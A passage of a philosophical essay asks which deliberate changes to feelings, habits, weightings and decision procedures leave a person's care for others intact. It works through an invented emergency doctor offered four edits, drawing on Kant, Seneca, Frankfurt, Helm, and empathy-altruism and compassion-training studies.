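# Caring About Others and the Psychology That Carries It Out: Which Changes Leave Concern Intact?

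## What is concern for others for their own sake, and what carries it out?

To care about someone for their own sake is to want their life to go well, whether or not anything else comes of it. Parents usually care about their children this way, friends care about each other this way, and some people extend the same concern to strangers they will never meet. Moral philosophers call this attitude altruism, and have mostly asked whether people really have it and how much of it morality demands.

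Once people can deliberately change a mind, their own or someone else's, another question is which changes leave its concern for others intact. Care affects other people only through feelings, habits of response, a sense of how much each person's needs count, and a way of choosing what to do. Drugs, therapy, training and long practice can alter all of these, and developers routinely retrain AI systems in ways that alter how those systems treat people. Some changes would leave a person caring as much as before but acting on it differently, while others would end the person's care, and observers might not notice for a while.

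In this report, an *edit* is any deliberate change to an agent's goals or to the psychology that serves them, whoever makes it. The *earlier self* and *later self* are the agent just before and just after the edit. The *implementation* of someone's care is the set of emotions, dispositions, weightings and decision procedures through which that care produces action.

### Ends and means

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* entry calls an act altruistic only if the person does it at least partly to benefit someone else for that other person's sake. The phrase "for that other person's sake" distinguishes *terminal* (some writers say ultimate) concern, where the explanation stops at the other person's good, from *instrumental* concern, where that good matters as a means to something else.

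The encyclopedia gives a clear example of terminal concern. A parent acts now so that young children will be a little more likely to prosper decades later, after the parent has died. The parent will never learn whether the plan worked, and so can't expect any pleasure from its success. For an example of instrumental concern, suppose a shopkeeper drives a sick cashier to a clinic only because the shop can't open without her. If a replacement walked in, the shopkeeper would no longer have a reason to drive her.

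Most real actions have mixed motives. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a woman drives slowly past playing children because she does not want to hurt them and because she does not want a conviction for reckless driving. Her caution is both altruistic and self-interested, although no single motive can be both. Schmidtz (2008), in *Reasons for Altruism*, gives an example with three motives, in which Robin Hood may rob to help the poor, to look good and to hurt the rich.

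Some philosophers, the psychological egoists, hold that terminal concern for others does not exist. One of their arguments is that every desire works like hunger. On this view, a hungry person really wants the feeling of having eaten, so a generous person must really want the feeling of having given. A parent who plans for their children's lives after the parent's own death is a good counterexample, because the parent will not be alive to feel anything when the plan succeeds. The example shows that not every desire *must* work like hunger, but how often people act from terminal concern is an empirical question that psychologists still dispute.

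Terminal concern does not require sacrifice. A man too ill to use his theatre ticket, who rings the box office so that someone else can have the seat, acts purely for another and loses nothing. Terminal concern also differs from doing right by people. Someone who returns a borrowed book on the promised day keeps their word, while someone who gives a friend a book because the friend will enjoy it acts from care. Schmidtz draws the same distinction between *respect*, which accepts limits on how one may treat people, and *concern*, which is about how their lives go. A person can have either without the other. Schmidtz's Joe would never violate anyone's rights but has no interest in how anyone fares, while his Jane wants to feed the poor and would happily take other people's money to do it.

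Someone can also feel strongly about a person without caring about them for their own sake. Wonderly (2016), in *On Being Attached*, describes Olivia, a grocery worker so fixated on a colleague that she sabotages his application to a distant college because she "needs him around". Wonderly calls this attachment, a felt need for a particular person or thing, and distinguishes it from caring because it focuses largely on the self. Someone can also be devoted to a craft without caring about the people it serves. The encyclopedia gives the example of a student of literature who wants *Ulysses* to have good readers for the novel's sake and has no interest in whether reading it does them good. A doctor could likewise love medicine without any interest in whether it does patients good.

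### The four parts of an implementation

*Emotions* alert a person to someone's trouble and make it feel urgent. In an example Schmidtz borrows from the economist Amartya Sen, one person feels sick on learning that others are being tortured, while another feels no worse but thinks the torture is wrong and is ready to act against it. Both may do the same thing about it, but emotion drives only the first person's response.

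*Dispositions* are settled tendencies to act or react in a certain way without deliberating each time. A nurse who turns towards a cry before deciding to has one. So does a person who tells the truth without working out whether a lie would benefit them.

*Weightings* determine how much each person's good counts relative to everyone else's. Almost everybody gives more weight to their own children than to other people's. Two people can care about the same individuals and still act very differently because they weigh those individuals' good differently.

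A *decision procedure* is the method a person uses to choose an act. It is distinct from the standard they use to judge which results are good. A lifeguard's standard may be that every swimmer gets home safely. Her procedure may be to scan the water in a fixed pattern every thirty seconds, without asking each time who most needs watching. She follows the pattern because she thinks it saves more swimmers than following her hunches would.

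This list puts emotions among the things that *carry out* care. Some philosophers would object that emotions are a large part of what care *is*, and that a change to a person's feelings can therefore be a change to the concern itself. So the line between care and what carries it out depends on what caring consists of, and there are at least three serious proposals about that.

### A pattern of emotions

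In *Freedom of the Heart*, Helm explains caring mainly in terms of emotion. He holds that to care about something is to want it to go well, and also to be afraid when something threatens it, hopeful when things look promising, angry at whoever gets in the way and frustrated when efforts keep failing. These reactions share a focus and are subject to a kind of rational requirement, since a person who cares ought to react when the thing they care about is in danger and not when nothing has happened to it. Helm calls the pattern "projectible", meaning that it extends to situations that have not come up, so what someone *would* feel counts along with what they do feel. Desires are also part of the pattern and have to be roughly consistent with the emotions.

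Franklin-Hall and Jaworska, in *Holding on to Reasons of the Heart*, start from the same idea but require more, because a person may feel glad when the local team wins and glum when it loses even though the team is not really important to them. On their account, the emotional dispositions must be pervasive and lasting, and the person must stay alert to changes in how the other is doing. Caring must also shape the person's reasoning, so that they see helpful acts as things to be done and find harmful ones hard even to consider. Shoemaker (2003), in *Caring, Identification, and Agency*, takes a similar view, and Wonderly quotes his description of caring as "the great motivator".

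On this view, care persists only if enough of the pattern does, both in actual reactions and in those that would occur. The pattern can have gaps. Helm allows that a spurned parent who wishes he cared less about his child still cares. The view also requires little memory or belief. Franklin-Hall and Jaworska's main example is Doris, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who has forgotten that her carer, Debbie, is her daughter. Doris still shows signs of concern for Debbie's happiness and takes comfort in her company, and Franklin-Hall and Jaworska argue that someone in her condition can still love.

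### A desire for another's good

*In Praise of Desire* (Arpaly and Schroeder 2014) bases its account of concern on intrinsic desire, which is wanting something as an end. On this account, to care about a person is to want that person's good intrinsically.

Much then depends on what a desire is. Arpaly and Schroeder take intrinsic desires to be brain states that commonly cause urges to act, feelings, and shifts of attention and learning. They deny that a desire is simply an urge, because the link is contingent and the state could exist without some of its usual effects. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' discussion of *In Praise of Desire*, they identify desiring something with its being an object of the brain's reward system, which in humans and many other animals runs on dopamine. Part of the evidence comes from addiction, in which people can intensely want a drug that they neither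 enjoy nor expect to enjoy.

The reviewer accepts that evidence but doubts the identification. Arpaly and Schroeder note that people with Parkinson's disease, whose dopamine system is damaged, lose motivation. That may show only that desires need dopamine to produce action, so desires could still arise elsewhere, for example from a judgement about what would be best. The objection seems fair, but it weakens a theory about where in the brain desire is located, not the more general proposal that care is an intrinsic desire.

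On this account, the desire has to persist and keep the same object. Arpaly and Schroeder show why the object matters in their discussion of Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who shields the runaway slave Jim. They credit Huck with wanting everyone to receive respect, and praise him for acting on that desire. If he had only wanted never to hand a friend over to the authorities, he would have done the same thing that day but would not have deserved that praise. An edit could make the same kind of substitution in someone's desires, and no one would see a difference until the two desires led to different actions.

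Franklin-Hall and Jaworska deny that caring about something requires desiring it. A loved one may be so unpleasant that you do not want their company, but if this pains you, they say, you still care about being with them. The example is persuasive about caring for someone's company, but it does less to show that you could care about another person's good, which is the kind of care at issue here, without wanting that person to do well.

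### A commitment of the will

Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, distinguishes caring about something from merely wanting it. A person may want to flick a crumb off the table and be content to act on that desire, yet not care about it, because they wouldn't mind if the desire vanished. Someone who cares about a thing also wants to go on wanting it. They regard neglecting the desire as a lapse, and they take steps to refresh it when it fades.

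This rests on what Frankfurt calls identifying with a desire. A desire counts as a person's own when the person accepts it. In his example, a father suddenly has an impulse to kill the son he loves. The impulse is real, but the father recoils from it, and Frankfurt says it gives him no reason at all to act. Acceptance need not be a decision, and people cannot always choose what they care about. Frankfurt thinks love in particular cannot simply be chosen. Loving someone partly means treating the fact that an act would do them good as an especially strong reason to do it.

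Feeling is not essential to caring on Frankfurt's account. In *The Reasons of Love*, as quoted in the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of the book, he describes love as "a configuration of the will" that consists in practical concern for the beloved's good. Elsewhere, in a passage quoted in Nimtz's *Love's Labours Lost?* (2000), he writes that such concern is "neither equivalent to nor entailed by any type of feeling or cognition". So for care to persist, the desire for the other's good must persist, and the person must remain committed to keeping it. Anyone who cares in this sense is therefore disposed to resist changes to her psychology that would let the desire die.

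Helm thinks that these conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for caring. A housewife of the 1950s might take real pride in a well-run home without ever having reflected on whether she wanted that life, so care does not need a reflective decision. This objection applies more to Frankfurt's earlier papers than to the lectures, where he says that our responses to our own desires need not be especially thoughtful. Helm's other case is harder to answer. A person may sincerely want to be someone who wants to help the victims of a distant famine, with no inner conflict about it, and still not care about them. Frankfurt could reply that such a person would probably let the wish lapse without regret, in which case he too would say that they do not care. But that reply does not cover someone who kept the desire for years, acted on it every time, and still felt nothing.

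### The helper who feels nothing

One hypothetical case is a man who for twenty years has brought a housebound neighbour her groceries, sat with her when she was ill and rearranged his week when she needed driving somewhere. He has never felt worry, relief or gladness on her account, and nothing that could happen to her would make him feel them. Kant's famous philanthropist, who goes on helping after grief has numbed his sympathy, is a similar case.

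Helm thinks the man does not care about her, because it makes no sense to say that someone cares about a thing if they would not respond emotionally to anything that happened to it.

For Arpaly and Schroeder, whether the man cares would depend on his motive for the groceries. If he wants his neighbour to be well as an end, he cares, and the feelings he lacks are only effects that such a desire usually has. If he wants to keep a promise he once made to her husband, he does not care about her, however well he treats her. Frankfurt would agree about the promise. He would count the man as caring if the man wants her good for its own sake and would regard losing that desire as a failing in himself.

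Philosophers have offered several cases in support of unfeeling care, some stronger than others. Cicero approved of Anaxagoras, who responded calmly to news of his son's death by saying he had always known his child was mortal. Wonderly thinks the Stoics opposed the suffering that comes from wanting what one can no longer have, but would still expect a father to care about his son. This supports the possibility of care without anguish, but not of care without any feeling. Martha Nussbaum goes further in a passing remark cited in *Artificial Persons* (2026): gods without bodies could "care deeply about something in the world" because they had the thoughts and intentions that go with attachment. *Artificial Persons* also grants that in humans, taking others to matter characteristically involves feeling. Nussbaum's remark shows that a thoughtful philosopher finds unfeeling care conceivable,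 but it is weak evidence about any actual person.

The example on the other side is Helm's Martin, an executive who realises that he is missing his children's lives and resolves to care about what interests them. At first he can only force himself through the motions, and nearly everyone would agree with Helm that he does not care yet. But Martin finds his daughter's football matches a chore, so he seems to lack the desire as well as the feelings, and we cannot tell from his case which lack keeps him from caring. The example of the neighbour's helper is designed to separate the two, and people's intuitions about it differ.

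Perhaps none of the three accounts is right. *Five Theses About Caring* argues by elimination that caring is a psychological state of its own kind, found in people and some animals, that cannot be reduced to belief, desire or emotion. If so, a pattern of feeling or a steady desire could still be good evidence of caring without being what caring consists of.

### A doctor and four edits

In an invented example, an emergency doctor works in a small-town hospital near a motorway. Some of her patients are regulars with chronic illnesses she has treated for years. Others are strangers who arrive by ambulance and whom she will never see again. She cares about all of them for their own sake, and would want them to recover even if nobody ever learned who had treated them. Their pain distresses her, and the distress draws her to the bedside. She decides case by case whom to see first, and a stranger's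 recovery matters as much to her as a regular's. She usually keeps her promises, but breaks one when somebody else's need is plainly greater.

A clinic offers her four edits. Each is safe and permanent, and directly changes only what its description mentions. She may take any, all or none of them.

- **Edit A.** She stops feeling distress at her patients' pain. She still notices the pain and can still judge how bad it is.
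- **Edit B.** A fixed triage rule, a rule for sorting patients by urgency, replaces her case-by-case judgement. She scores breathing, pulse and alertness, and treats people in order of score even when her instinct disagrees.
- **Edit C.** Strangers count half as much to her as her regular patients. Suppose an hour of her time would do three units of good for a stranger or two for a regular. Before the edit she goes to the stranger. After it the stranger's three units count as one and a half, and she goes to the regular.
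- **Edit D.** She keeps every promise, even when breaking it would help more. If she has told a frightened patient that she will sit with him at six, she sits with him at six, although she could do more good in the next room.

Edit A changes an emotion, B a decision procedure, C a weighting and D a disposition. The boundaries are not perfectly sharp, since D could also be described as adding a rule to her decision procedure. But after D she no longer considers breaking promises, and she does not consult a rule about them.

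### Why she agreed, and what is left

Suppose the doctor accepts edit A. She might do it out of care for her patients, who suffer when distress makes her hands shake, or for herself, because she wants to sleep at night. Her motive doesn't settle whether she still cares about her patients afterward, because she ends up the same either way, apart from what she remembers about why she agreed. If she still cares in one case, it is hard to see how she could have stopped caring in the other.

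Schmidtz notes in a footnote that a person can have one reason for acquiring a disposition and, once they have it, act for a quite different one. Someone may cultivate a taste for vegetables out of concern for their health and end up eating vegetables because they like them. Likewise, whether an act is altruistic depends on the reason that moves it, not on the reason for acquiring the disposition behind it. Schmidtz's own argument relies on this distinction. He thinks that people with nothing but themselves to care about have too little to live for, and so have a self-regarding reason to develop concern for others. The plan works only if the new concern stops being a means and becomes an end in its own right, in which case a change made for selfish reasons has produced real concern for others.

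A change made entirely out of care can also remove that care. Suppose the clinic had a fifth treatment that made the doctor a far better surgeon but left her interested only in her salary. She might take it in tears, for her patients' sake, because more of them would live. Her informed approval, or endorsement, beforehand would be just as sincere, even though she would no longer care about them afterward.

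So whether care remains depends on what moves the later self. Helm's account of Martin suggests what to look for. While Martin cheers at his daughter's matches because he thinks a good father should, his cheering depends on a further desire, and he is only simulating care. If his effort succeeds, that intermediate desire no longer plays a part, and he cheers because she has scored. An edit might remove such a desire or add one. After edit D, when the doctor sits down at six beside the frightened patient, she could be there because he is frightened or because she said she would be.

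## Can care survive a change in feelings?

Edit A removes the doctor's distress at her patients' pain and leaves the rest of her psychology unchanged. Seneca in the first century and Kant in the eighteenth each described someone rather like her, who helps others without feeling what most of us feel at the sight of suffering. Both thought that lacking this feeling made the help better.

### Kant's philanthropist and Seneca's sage

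Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), starts with a man who delights in other people's happiness and helps them without any thought of gain. Then grief extinguishes his sympathy, and he is too occupied with his own troubles to be moved by other people's. He still has the means to help, and he "tears himself out of this deadly insensibility" and helps because it is his duty. Kant thinks the man's help has genuine moral worth only now. His earlier help deserved praise and encouragement but not esteem, Kant argues, because sympathy is an inclination like the love of honour, which does good when it happens to lead to something useful.

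Kant adds a second man, who never had much sympathy in the first place. He is honest but cold, bears his own troubles patiently and expects other people to do the same. Kant thinks this man can also help from duty, and that his character is then worth more than a good-natured temperament would be. The same idea explains how scripture can command people to love their enemies, since anyone can do good on command even though nobody can feel affection that way. Kant calls doing good from duty "practical" love, and love as a feeling "pathological" love.

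All this concerns moral worth, and a person could deserve the highest esteem for helping someone they don't care about. Whether the philanthropist still cares depends on what he wants when he helps. Kant says that an action done from duty gets its worth from the principle behind it, not from the result it aims at. In a footnote he adds that respect for a person is respect for the moral law, of which the person gives an example. On that reading, the philanthropist resembles someone who returns a borrowed book because it is due. But his duty is to do people good, and he can't do that without attending to what would be good for them, so he may also want their good for its own sake. We could test this by convincing him that he had no duty to help a particular man after all. If he then lost interest in the man, he had been acting only out of duty. If he still wanted to know whether the man was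 all right, he probably cared about him.

Seneca's essay to the emperor Nero, *Of Clemency*, describes a case closer to the doctor's. Seneca approves of mercy but calls pity a disorder of the mind, brought on by the sight of others' misery. His ideal wise man never feels pity but does everything a pitying person would do. He comforts people who are crying without crying himself, helps the shipwrecked sailor, takes in the exile, frees the captive and buries even the criminal, all with a calm mind and an unchanged face.

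Seneca's main practical argument is that sorrow makes people bad at helping, because someone who is upset is poor at assessing a situation, thinking of solutions and avoiding danger. He also thinks that pity goes to the wrong people, because it responds to misfortune regardless of its cause. He complains that some onlookers are so moved by the tears of the worst criminals that they would let them out of prison if they could. His argument about sorrow does not depend on his view of who deserves help, which a modern reader may not share.

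Seneca's wise man doesn't feel the pain of pity, but he keeps his goodwill. He helps willingly, looks kindly on everyone in trouble and shows no disgust at a withered leg or wrinkled skin. Kant's philanthropist has lost the goodwill too, at least as a feeling, and has to drag himself into action. Seneca's case therefore supports the claim that care can survive without distress, which is what the doctor needs to know. Kant's case would support the stronger claim that care can survive without any warmth, but only if the philanthropist does care.

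### The sentimentalist reply

Sentimentalists, philosophers in the tradition of David Hume and Adam Smith, give sympathy and affection a central place in moral life. They would say that someone with no sympathy may have a duty or a policy, but no longer cares about anyone. The *Altruism* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the reasoning by comparing compassion to grief. Grief can't bring anyone back, yet it is the right response to the death of someone you love. Compassion is likewise the right response to suffering, whether or not it leads to anything useful. On this view, if someone sees suffering, feels nothing and does nothing, their main fault is feeling nothing, and their failure to act follows from that.

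The entry also disputes Kant's view that sympathetic people help others because they enjoy it. It uses Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that can give people any experience they like. Suppose a compassionate woman could either enter the machine and feel great joy at seeming to help people, or stay outside and feel less joy at really helping them. If her compassion is genuine, she will stay outside, because she wants other people to be better off and her joy comes from seeing that happen.

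According to the entry, the grieving philanthropist is not to blame, but he is still morally defective. If he volunteers to read to blind people, he can't pass on a love of books that he doesn't feel. When he hears that his grown-up children are in trouble, he is unmoved, although he will do whatever a parent is obliged to do.

The reading example is the weaker of the two. It shows that the philanthropist has become worse company, which is a real loss to the people he reads to, but someone can be dull company and still want you to do well. The example of the children is harder to dismiss. Most people would doubt that their father loved them if they learned that he had felt nothing on hearing bad news about them, even if he had promptly sent money. But they might change their minds if they found out that he was in deep mourning and that nothing at all could move him.

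Sentimentalists can also accept some deliberate numbness. The encyclopedia describes a nurse in a war zone who trains herself to feel little when the wounded cry out, because she will save more of them that way. Compassion would be fitting, but she has stronger reasons to be effective. She does this for their sake, so it would be strange to say she has stopped caring about them. But her numbness is temporary, whereas Edit A is permanent, and she could presumably still weep for the wounded after the war.

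So the sentimentalist reply shows that people without sympathy lack something that good relationships usually contain, but it doesn't show that they don't care. To do that, it would have to establish that feeling is part of caring, and not just something that usually comes with it.

### What feelings do for a person who cares

Feelings help people notice need, but alarms, checklists and a habit of asking patients how they are could replace much of that help. Some evidence also suggests that people can understand others without feeling much for them. *Social cognition in aggressive offenders* compared offenders with a control group, about sixty people in all. The offenders reported less compassion than the controls after upsetting videos, though the difference was statistically borderline. They had no special difficulty working out what other people were thinking. Edit A could therefore plausibly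 spare the doctor's ability to recognise pain, as the clinic says it will. The offenders also show that a person can recognise someone's suffering without minding it.

We also use our feelings to rank needs by urgency, though not always well. In another example from the encyclopedia, you are on your way to a meeting of a group that prevents drownings when you pass a drowning child who cries out to you. If you miss the meeting, the group will have to suspend its work for months and many people will drown. The child's cries will move you far more than the thought of the others, whom you can't see or hear. That may or may not be a reason to stop for the child, but the strength of your feeling depends on who is in earshot, not on how many people are at risk. Emergency doctors know this problem, since a patient with a broken wrist may scream while one who is bleeding internally lies quiet. After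 edit A, the doctor can still judge how bad each patient's pain is, so she still has a basis for ranking their needs and may even rank them better.

It is less clear whether anything else could supply the drive to help. According to the encyclopedia entry, a judgement can. You see an off-putting stranger who seems to be in pain or confused, you think you ought to ask whether he needs help, and you ask. That explanation includes no feeling, or even a wish to help him. Kant would agree, and Arpaly and Schroeder would partly agree, but they would look for an intrinsic desire behind the judgement. But a judgement that moves you on a quiet afternoon may not get you out of bed at four in the morning for the sixth time that week. If distress used to get the doctor out of bed, the doctor could do less after the edit while caring as much as before.

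On Helm's account, feelings are also part of what caring is, so nothing else could fully replace them. Someone who had alarms, rules and a sense of duty in place of every feeling would help others reliably but wouldn't care about them. Arpaly and Schroeder would disagree with this conclusion, and so would Frankfurt.

No experiment could settle that disagreement by itself, because the disagreement is about what counts as caring. Experiments can show whether distress, warmth and helping occur without one another in actual people. They can also show, though with more difficulty, what people who help are ultimately trying to achieve.

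### Wanting to help and wanting relief

According to an anecdote in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, the philosopher Thomas Hobbes once gave money to a beggar. When asked why, he said that the gift relieved both the beggar's distress and his own distress at seeing it. If Hobbes wanted only his own relief, the beggar's good was just a means to it.

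Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, defend the opposite view, the empathy-altruism hypothesis. They propose that empathic emotion toward someone produces motivation whose ultimate goal is to benefit that person. They use "empathic emotion", or "empathic concern", to mean feelings directed at the other person, such as sympathy and compassion. Psychologists distinguish these from personal distress, which is being upset or uncomfortable oneself.

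Hobbes and a true altruist will both help, so to tell them apart, Batson's group let some people leave. Someone who wants only to stop feeling bad can do that by walking away, and will help less often when leaving is easy. But the victim will suffer just as much either way, so leaving achieves nothing for someone who wants the victim to be better off.

In a well-known 1981 experiment, 44 women students watched what they took to be live video of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks. The experimenters raised some participants' empathy by telling them that Elaine's values and interests were much like their own. Some participants knew they would have to watch only two of her ten trials, while others would have to watch them all. Each then had the chance to take the remaining shocks in Elaine's place. Each of the four groups had eleven women. Among those given little reason for empathy,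 seven volunteered when they would otherwise have had to keep watching, but only two did when they were free to go. Among those told that Elaine was like them, nine volunteered when they would have had to keep watching and ten when they were free to go.

*Altruism: Myth or Reality?*, an article in the magazine *In-Mind*, reports a consistent result across more than half a dozen experiments with this logic. People with little empathic concern help less when they can easily leave, but people with a lot of it don't. The experiments use this pattern of helping to infer the helper's ultimate goal, which hardly any other research on feelings and helping tries to do.

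One egoist reply is that leaving the room may not bring relief, because people who feel for Elaine expect to go on thinking about her. A 2009 experiment by Stocks and his associates tested this by varying how easily participants thought they could stop thinking about the victim. Empathy went with helping even when participants thought this would be fairly easy. Doris, Stich and colleagues (2025), who describe the experiment in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, conclude that altruism explains the results better than the wish to escape one's own distress, at least in situations like Batson's.

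Cialdini and colleagues (1997) proposed instead that helpers feel at one with the person in need, so that they are in a sense helping themselves. They measured this "oneness" by asking people to pick from seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles and to rate how far they would use "we" for themselves and the other person. In three studies, oneness seemed to account for the helping and empathy seemed to add nothing. Batson's group found faults in the method and ran two experiments without them, in which empathy mattered again. The proposal also has a philosophical problem. A woman of thirty who saves for her old age is looking after herself, because she will be the old woman who spends the money. Nobody who picks two heavily overlapping circles thinks that she and the stranger are the same person in that way.

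Most of these experiments were small, and many small psychology experiments have failed when other researchers repeated them. The link between empathy and helping has held up so far. McAuliffe and colleagues tested it in a preregistered online study of 680 people in 2018 and called the results "unambiguously supportive". But egoists also expect empathic people to help more, so a larger sample makes the link more certain without showing what the helpers wanted.

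Doris and colleagues think that two other kinds of explanation remain open. Batson tried hard to convince participants that nobody would know what they had chosen, but a believer might still have wanted to avoid punishment by God. People may also help to uphold a principle or to comply with a norm they have absorbed from their culture. Batson accepted that there was no clear evidence for or against principles as ultimate goals. This matters here because Kant's philanthropist helps on principle, and nobody has yet designed an experiment that would reliably distinguish him from someone who cares.

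The most useful result for the doctor concerns the women who felt little empathy for Elaine. On Batson's interpretation, they were moved mostly by their own discomfort, and nine of the eleven who could easily escape it did so. If edit A removes only that kind of feeling, it removes one that leads people to help mainly when they have no other way to relieve it.

The edit ends the doctor's distress at once without helping her patients, which makes it an easier escape than any experimenter could arrange. If relief was all she ever wanted from treating them, she now has it, and her only remaining reasons to treat them are things like her salary. If she wanted them to get well, she has as much reason to treat them as before. So if she seemed to lose interest in her patients after the edit, she may not have cared about them before it, or she may still want them well but have relied on distress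 to motivate her. An observer could look at how she responds to a reminder or a rota that gets her to the bedside. She would welcome it if she still wanted her patients well, and see no point in it if she had never cared.

A broader edit that also removed her sympathy would be riskier. Batson (2009) leaves open whether altruism has sources other than empathic concern. Eighteen-month-old toddlers will cross a room, unprompted and unrewarded, to pick up a clothespin that an adult has dropped, and Batson thinks that much helping by children and other primates probably does not come from empathy. He says that either this helping isn't altruistic or altruism has another source, which he considers unproven but worth exploring. Until someone finds such a source, nobody can be sure that a person without sympathy would have anything to replace it.

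### Training compassion without distress

Seneca assumed that a person could lose the pain of pity and keep the goodwill. Researchers have tried to train people to do roughly that. In *Differential pattern of functional brain plasticity after compassion and empathy training*, Klimecki and colleagues (2013) taught volunteers to share other people's feelings more fully, and then taught the same volunteers compassion. A control group practised memory techniques. After the empathy training, videos of people suffering made the volunteers feel worse than before. The compassion training reversed this effect and raised their positive feelings, even though the videos still showed suffering. Brain scans showed that empathy training increased activity in regions that earlier studies had linked to empathy for pain, while compassion training increased activity in a separate network.

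According to *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes*, 25 women took the two courses and 28 the memory training, and the researchers did not assign them at random. Each course lasted a day, with practice at home. The amount of practice did not predict any of the results, which is a little worrying, since if the practice was responsible, one would expect people who practised more to change more. The volunteers also knew what compassion training was supposed to do. The experiment measured feelings and brain activity, but did not test whether anyone helped more or wanted anything different.

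*Short-Term Compassion Training Increases Prosocial Behavior in a Newly Developed Prosocial Game* (Leiberg, Klimecki and Singer, 2011) measured helping. In a silent six-hour day of training, 27 women developed warm feelings towards themselves, then a loved one, a neutral person, a difficult person and finally everyone, while repeating sentences such as "May you be happy". Another 32 women trained their memory for comparison. The women who had the compassion training became more helpful in a computer game. A more lifelike experiment had 39 participants, and in it a person in apparent pain entered a waiting room where every seat was taken. People who had taken a meditation course gave up their seats more often than people still waiting to take it. Neither experiment gave participants an easy way to escape their feelings, so neither shows whether the extra helping was for the other person's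 sake.

Two larger studies, both of which measured feelings, had less clear results. *Differential benefits of mental training types* reports on 332 people in a programme with separate modules on attention, on compassion and on understanding other minds. The compassion module raised people's ratings of their own compassion the most, but only slightly more than the module on understanding minds. The effect also depended on the order of the modules, and was clear in one group but not statistically significant in two others. *Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice*, a randomised trial of training by phone app, found a small rise in self-reported compassion for others, of about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation, and a slightly larger rise in compassion towards oneself.

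Edit A would have a problem if people had to feel bad to keep paying attention to suffering. *Visual Attention to Suffering After Compassion Training* compared compassion training with training in reappraisal, in which people reinterpret an upsetting scene so that it upsets them less. After compassion training, people who looked more at images of suffering tended to show less activity in a brain region that includes part of the insula, which other studies had linked to empathy for pain. The pattern was reversed after reappraisal training. This is a correlation, and the study didn't measure helping or goals, but it suggests that some people can keep looking at suffering while reacting to it less strongly.

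*A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, a 2025 review, describes the separation of empathy from compassion in the brain as one of the significant discoveries of meditation research. Much of the early work compared novices with Buddhist monks and other long-term meditators, who may well have been unusual before they started, so the trials with beginners are better evidence for someone like the doctor. Those trials make it fairly likely that she could face a patient's pain with less distress and just as much warmth, although they depend heavily on people's reports of their own feelings.

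### Painkillers and doctors

A drug is closer to what the clinic offers than a meditation course is. In *A Social Analgesic*, Mischkowski, Crocker and Way (2019) begin from evidence that the painkiller paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) reduces empathy for other people's suffering. That evidence includes two experiments with 80 and 114 American students. Each student drank a liquid with or without 1,000 milligrams of the drug, and neither the students nor the experimenter knew which. An hour later, the students read about people who had, for instance, cut a finger or lost a father.

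In the first experiment, students who had taken the drug rated their own distress over the physical injuries 2.15 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.75 for those on the placebo. In the second, the researchers also measured empathic concern, which fell from 2.00 to 1.68. Students on the drug felt less concern, too, when they watched two players shut a third out of an online ball game. Across both experiments, the drug lowered distress and concern by a little under half a standard deviation each, and students' ratings of other people's pain by about a quarter of one.

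Real treatments may not be as selective as Edit A, which is supposed to remove distress and nothing else. Paracetamol reduced compassion about as much as distress, and may also have slightly reduced people's recognition of pain. The experiments measured feelings and judgements but did not test whether the students became less willing to help, which the researchers thought somebody should find out. Mischkowski and colleagues later found that the drug also makes people share less in others' *good* feelings, so it seems to dull emotional responses to other people quite generally.

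Still, nobody would say that a mother cares less about her son for the few hours after she takes paracetamol for a headache. *A pill as a quick solution* cites an estimate that 23 per cent of American adults take the drug in any given week, so a great many people would temporarily care less if it had that effect. Helm and other defenders of the emotional account can agree that she cares as much as ever, because they identify care with a lasting pattern of responses, including those a person would have in other circumstances. The drug dulls her responses for an afternoon but leaves that pattern in place. They could not give this answer if the change in her responses were permanent.

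Working as a doctor may have a lasting effect on how a person responds to others' pain. Decety and colleagues (2010) recorded electrical brain activity in doctors and other people as they looked at pictures of body parts being pricked by a needle or touched by a cotton bud. The other people's brains responded differently to the two kinds of picture within a fraction of a second. The researchers detected no such difference in the doctors, and suggested that a muted response might free a doctor's attention for treating the patient. Seneca made essentially the same argument about sorrow and planning.

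The recordings don't show whether practicing medicine made the doctors like this or whether they had always been like this and so found medicine bearable. The researchers also didn't measure how the doctors treated their patients or what they wanted for them, and the doctors were looking at photographs of strangers' hands rather than at patients. But if the finding is right, many doctors already live with a mild version of edit A, and few patients would conclude from this that their doctor doesn't care whether they recover.

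### Does the doctor still care after edit A?

On Arpaly and Schroeder's account, she still cares about her patients after the edit if she wanted them to be well as an end before it. Her distress was one effect of that desire, and the edit removes the distress but leaves the desire and its object unchanged. If she had only ever wanted to stop feeling bad, like Hobbes on the least generous reading of the anecdote, then she did not care about her patients before the edit either.

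Frankfurt would reach the same conclusion. After the edit, she can still want her patients to recover, accept that desire as her own and work to maintain it. That may take more effort, because distress used to remind her of patients she was neglecting. But the edit removes only her distress at their pain, so the thought of one day not caring what happened to them could still alarm her. Frankfurt does not require even that alarm, as long as she would regard ceasing to care as a failing and try to prevent it.

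On Helm's account, the answer depends on what "distress" covers. If it means only the discomfort that makes her hands shake, she can still be afraid that a patient will die, sorry that he is in pain, angry at a supplier who sends faulty equipment and glad when the patient goes home. Most of the pattern remains, including a response to his pain, and Helm allows for gaps, so on this reading she still cares. The training experiments make it believable that a person could have these emotions without the discomfort.

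If the word instead covers every unpleasant feeling about a patient's pain, including sorrow, she would be glad when the pain stopped but feel nothing about it while it lasted. That is hard to make sense of if the patient matters to her. She would still fear for his life, so she would not be like the neighbour's helper who feels nothing at all. But Helm thinks that a person who cares ought to respond when what she cares about is being harmed, and the edit would permanently prevent that response to one of the most common harms she sees. He could reasonably say that she still cared whether her patients lived but no longer fully cared whether they were in pain. She should ask the clinic which meaning it intends before she signs.

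## Can care survive a change in habits or ways of deciding?

Edits B and D don't change the doctor's feelings. After edit B she sorts her patients by a fixed rule, and after edit D she keeps every promise she makes. In both cases she no longer asks, when she acts, what would do her patients the most good. A caring doctor could stop asking this, because people who care about others seldom ask it, and some would help less if they asked it more.

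### Standards and procedures

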